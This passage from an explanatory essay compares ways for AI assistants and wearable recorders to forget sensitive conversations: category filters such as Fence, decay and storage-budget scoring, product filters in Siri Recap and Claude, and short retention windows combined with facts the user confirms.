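1. The user chooses which categories to protect. All 15 are on at the start.
2. A language model running locally, Qwen3.5-9B, labels each message with any categories that apply.
3. If a label matches a protected category, Fence immediately keeps the whole conversation out of long-term memory and deletes it after 24 hours. The user can extend this to three days or a week.
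4. The user can overrule Fence, either by keeping the conversation in the chat history but out of memory, or by treating it as an ordinary one.

The chatbot can still use the information while the conversation lasts. To check the labelling, the researchers gave four models 1,300 messages, more than half of them artificial, and compared the results with the majority view of three people:

| Model | Correct labels that the model found | Share of the model's labels that were correct |
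|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93% | 64% |

Even the best model missed about one label in 18, and a third of the labels it assigned were wrong. Some wrong labels do no harm. For example, Fence still protects a health message mislabelled as finance if both categories are turned on. The three people also disagreed on 7% of the decisions, such as whether a severe workplace injury counts as a traumatic event.

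False alarms could be a bigger problem in everyday talk, where sensitive remarks are rarer. Qwen's scores imply that it wrongly applied a given label to about 4.5% of the messages that didn't fit it. If Maria's pendant records 1,000 remarks and ten concern health, then at the same error rates Qwen would flag eight of the ten and about 45 of the other 990, so around 85% of its health flags would be false. The real figure may be lower, because many of the test messages concerned another sensitive subject, which made them harder to distinguish from health messages than small talk would be.

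Fifteen people then tried Fence in sessions of about an hour. Each did the same task twice, in varying order, once with Fence and once with only the usual controls for viewing and deleting memories. Each task used a fictional version of something the participant had once wanted forgotten.

| Measure (median score) | Usual controls | Fence | People favouring Fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding what the system remembers | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12 of 15 |
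| Trust | 3 | 4 | 10 of 15 |
| Usability | 5.75 | 6.25 | 10 of 15 |
| Mental effort (lower is better) | 4 | 3 | 7 of 15 |

All the differences except the one in mental effort were statistically significant. Fence saved people some cleaning up, but they had to set up the categories and decide when to intervene. The usual controls did badly partly because only three of the 15 people found the page for managing memories, while seven asked the chatbot to forget.

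Xu and colleagues argue that the extra protection didn't make the assistant less useful to the participants. One session can't establish that, because nobody used the assistant again weeks later, when they might have noticed a missing fact. Some participants already thought Fence deleted too much. A novelist would want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past, and a long chat might contain months of harmless work alongside one private remark. A pendant would constantly record private and harmless details together. Tom's operation and the birthday dinner came up in the same forty minutes, so Fence would discard both. One participant suggested removing only the sensitive details, which would keep the dinner but require more precise labelling.

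### Memories that fade

Other designs give each memory a score that falls with time. Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FSFM*, a paper from the telecoms company China Mobile, borrow the forgetting curve of Hermann Ebbinghaus, a nineteenth-century psychologist who studied how quickly people forget:

R(t) = e^(−λt)

Here R is the score, t is the time since the memory was last reinforced, and λ is the decay rate. The half-life, h, is easier to think about. It is how long the score takes to halve, and λ = 0.693/h.

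Suppose the assistant gives the quarrel a half-life of 7 days and the allergy a half-life of 90 days, which correspond to decay rates of 0.099 and 0.0077 a day. After 30 days, the quarrel's score is e^(−2.97), or about 5%, and the allergy's is e^(−0.231), or about 79%.

| Days without use | Quarrel | Allergy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50% | 95% |
| 30 | 5% | 79% |
| 90 | 0.01% | 50% |
| 365 | Almost 0% | 6% |

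A score of 5% doesn't mean that only a twentieth of the quarrel is left. The text remains complete, and a thief can read all of it until the system deletes it. Some systems use such scores only for ranking. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is smarter now that it's learned to forget* describes a version of ChatGPT that moved saved memories up or down according to how recently and how often the user had mentioned them, without erasing any. (OpenAI has since described a background process, called "dreaming", that curates memories from the chat history.)

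Decay protects privacy only if the system deletes a memory when its score falls below some threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the system would delete the quarrel after 23 days and the allergy after 299. Unless something resets the score, exponential decay is therefore equivalent to a separate retention window for each kind of content. Someone still has to choose a half-life for each kind, and a half-life of 90 days is too short for an allergy.

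### When use renews a memory

Many systems reset a memory's age whenever someone uses it, on the theory that people use what matters to them. In an example by Gu and colleagues, a valuable memory's score falls for a few days, returns to about 95% when someone retrieves the memory, and then starts to fall again.

This can preserve exactly what a person wants forgotten. Suppose Maria asks for help with a message to Tom once a week, and the assistant looks up the quarrel each time. The quarrel's score never falls below 50%, so the assistant never deletes it. Meanwhile nobody asks about penicillin for ten months, so the assistant deletes the record of her allergy, even though that record's half-life is almost thirteen times as long as the quarrel's.

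If a system renews memories each time they are used, checking whether something is gone could also renew it. In the Fence study, one participant using the ordinary controls asked the chatbot to forget a phone number, then asked for the number to check. If the number had been fading instead of deleted, such a system might have counted that check as a reason to keep it.

Gu and colleagues also list emotional intensity as something that can affect how long a memory lasts. If strong feeling slows the decay, as it often does in people, the memory of a bitter quarrel would last even longer. A designer could avoid some of this by renewing a memory only when the wearer asks to keep it, or by setting a maximum age that use cannot extend.

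### Scores under a storage budget

A system can also give memories a fixed amount of space and delete those with the lowest scores when it is full. Gu and colleagues calculate the score from the quality of the content (40% of the weight), its business value (30%), its relevance over time (20%) and its safety (10%). A sensitive record loses two safety points and a dangerous one loses ten.

They tested this on two sets of more than 430,000 records each from a China Mobile customer-service assistant, with 1,000 dangerous examples added, and allowed the system to keep 70% of the total. It removed all the dangerous content but kept 53 to 54% of the sensitive records, 70 to 71% of the important ones and nearly all the "general" ones. The last result is odd because the general records were mostly generic or navigation messages, which the formula should rank low.

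So much sensitive material could survive partly because the penalty for being sensitive is only 0.2 points after weighting, while a record can earn up to 2.5 points for everything else. A detailed, useful message containing someone's address can easily outrank a harmless greeting. Gu and colleagues didn't measure what users thought of the results.

Alqithami (2025), in *Forgetful but Faithful*, gives sensitivity more influence. One of the paper's rules deletes the records with the highest value of

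removal priority = sensitivity × age × (1 − importance)

where sensitivity and importance run from 0 to 1. With invented scores for records that are 30 days old, it works like this:

| Record | Sensitivity | Importance | Removal priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel | 0.6 | 0.3 | 12.6 |
| Allergy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Restaurant tip | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Quarrel, after frequent use | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

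The rule removes the quarrel first and keeps the allergy, as Maria wants. But Alqithami's importance score rises with recent and frequent use, so if the assistant keeps retrieving the quarrel, the rule can end up removing the restaurant tip before it removes the quarrel.

Alqithami tested several deletion rules in 300 simulated runs, in which software agents with limited memory socialised and worked on projects. According to the abstract, a combination of rules did best, with an overall score of about 0.911. In the detailed results, however, that combination has the lowest score of the five rules reported, 0.589, and random deletion has the highest, 0.635. The overall score favours methods that use fewer resources, which helped random deletion.

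On privacy alone, deleting the oldest records first scored 0.75 and the combination scored 0.77, where 1 is best. The differences between the rules were not statistically significant, so the simulation gives no good evidence that scoring records by content protects privacy better than deleting them by age.

Another weakness of storage budgets for this purpose is that they delete nothing until the space runs out. Text takes up so little room that a phone might store transcripts of every quarrel Maria ever has without reaching its limit. A budget would protect Tom only if the designer set it far below what the hardware allows.

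### Filters in products

Two large companies already filter by content, but they exclude different things. Apple designed Siri Recap to omit hateful speech, language that promotes self-harm and some sensitive information. Apple's examples of sensitive information are financial data, government-assigned identifiers, authentication data and certain personal identifiers. A thief could use most of these to steal money or an identity. Health and relationships aren't among the examples, so the filter may well leave Tom's operation in the summary. Apple also warns that automated filtering "may not remove all sensitive information", and gives no figure for how much it misses.

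Anthropic filters the memory of its chatbot Claude by topic. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude by default doesn't store health, ethnicity, religion, politics, gender identity or similar subjects. Users can switch these topics on. In Anthropic's example, Claude would then take a gluten allergy into account when suggesting recipes. Claude never stores government identity numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even with the setting on.

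Claude is a chatbot, but a pendant with the same default would handle Maria's two remarks badly. It would discard the allergy because it is about health, and it might keep the quarrel because conflict between friends isn't on the list. Maria could let it save health information, but it might then save Tom's operation too. To reduce the risk that users lose information without knowing it, Anthropic shows a notice the first time Claude declines to save something because its topic is on the list.

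### Analysing speech in order to discard it

A rolling buffer can overwrite Tom's words without any software working out what they mean, but a content filter has to transcribe the remark about his operation and recognise it as medical before discarding it. If Tom objects to a machine analysing what he says, he has the same reason to object to the filter.

Where the analysis happens also matters. Fence labels messages on the local machine, but Google's servers generate the chatbot's replies, so they receive the conversation anyway. Xu and colleagues studied what stays in the user's memory and did not cover the provider's access. Apple doesn't specify on its support page whether Siri Recap's filter runs before or after the condensed transcript leaves the phone.

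Filtering can create a new record too. Participants in the Fence study wanted proof that the system had forgotten, and Xu and colleagues recommend a log that shows what triggered a rule, which category applied and what happened next. That is sensible for typed chat, but a pendant's log might read "Thursday, 3 p.m., café: health, not stored", from which Maria's flatmate would learn that someone at the table had a medical problem. A timer needs no such entry because it deletes everything.

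Xu and colleagues prefer filters that err on the side of discarding information, because a user can add back something that was wrongly left out but can't easily undo an unwanted memory. This reasoning holds only while the original exists, and Fence keeps it for at least 24 hours. If an assistant discarded the sound and transcript immediately, Maria would have to notice the gap and type the fact in herself, which she couldn't do if she had forgotten it too.

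Bystanders have no say in any of these settings. The survey asked people what they wanted a chatbot to forget about their own disclosures, and Maria alone would choose the categories for her pendant. One participant pointed out that a label such as "personal identifying information" encourages users to think only of themselves. A stricter rule for other people's information would help Tom, but the assistant would then have to work out whose health it was hearing about. The simplest way is to recognise voices, which creates another privacy problem.

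### A short window with a few things kept

Age limits and content filters have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. Suppose Maria's assistant picks up 100 remarks a year about other people's health and its filter misses 18, roughly the rate at which Qwen missed labels.

| Rule | Remarks still stored after a year |
|---|---|
| No limit | 100 |
| Filter only | 18 |
| Seven-day window only | About 2 |
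| Filter and seven-day window | 0.35 on average, so usually none |

Deleting all recordings after a week removes more than a content filter does, because sensitive material that the filter misses would otherwise build up in storage. Adding the filter mainly protects Tom during the week before the recordings are deleted. This assumes that the one-week limit also covers summaries and any other records made from the recordings, so that deleted material doesn't survive in them.

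The software still has to keep a record of the allergy. One solution is to delete everything after seven days except facts that Maria confirms through the kind of check the allergy study suggested. The software then doesn't have to guess what matters to her.

Confirmation would also keep the permanent record small. If the assistant proposed one 15-word fact for each of Maria's ten daily conversations and she accepted one in ten, she would save about 5,500 words a year. Saving a 75-word summary of every conversation would add up to about 274,000 words. But ten questions a day may be more than she will tolerate, and if she starts accepting every fact without reading it, the record would grow ten times as fast.

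She would also confirm things about Tom. After the quarrel, the first item she saves might be "Tom promised to lend me the deposit", which is the one he would least want her to keep. She would still lose the surgeon's name if she saw no reason to confirm it that week.

Companies and researchers have built or proposed several such mixtures, but few have tested them with users:

| Design | What goes early | What can stay | Published tests with users |
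|---|---|---|---|
| Siri Recap | Filtered details at once; unsaved summaries within seven days, if automatic deletion is on | Summaries the wearer saves | Reporters' trials |
| Fence | Conversations in protected categories, after 24 hours | Other conversations and the user's exceptions | 15 people, one session each, typing |
| Confirmed facts | Everything the user doesn't confirm | Short facts the user has checked | None; the allergy study tested only models |
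| FSFM | Low-scoring records, when space runs out | High-scoring records | None |

The longest test of a short window with real conversations is still the one done with the Personal Audio Loop. The device couldn't store anything permanently, so the test can't show which items people would have chosen to keep. A trial of confirmed items would need to run for several months and record how often wearers looked for something they had let expire. It should also count how many saved items were about other people and ask those people whether they would have agreed to their being saved.
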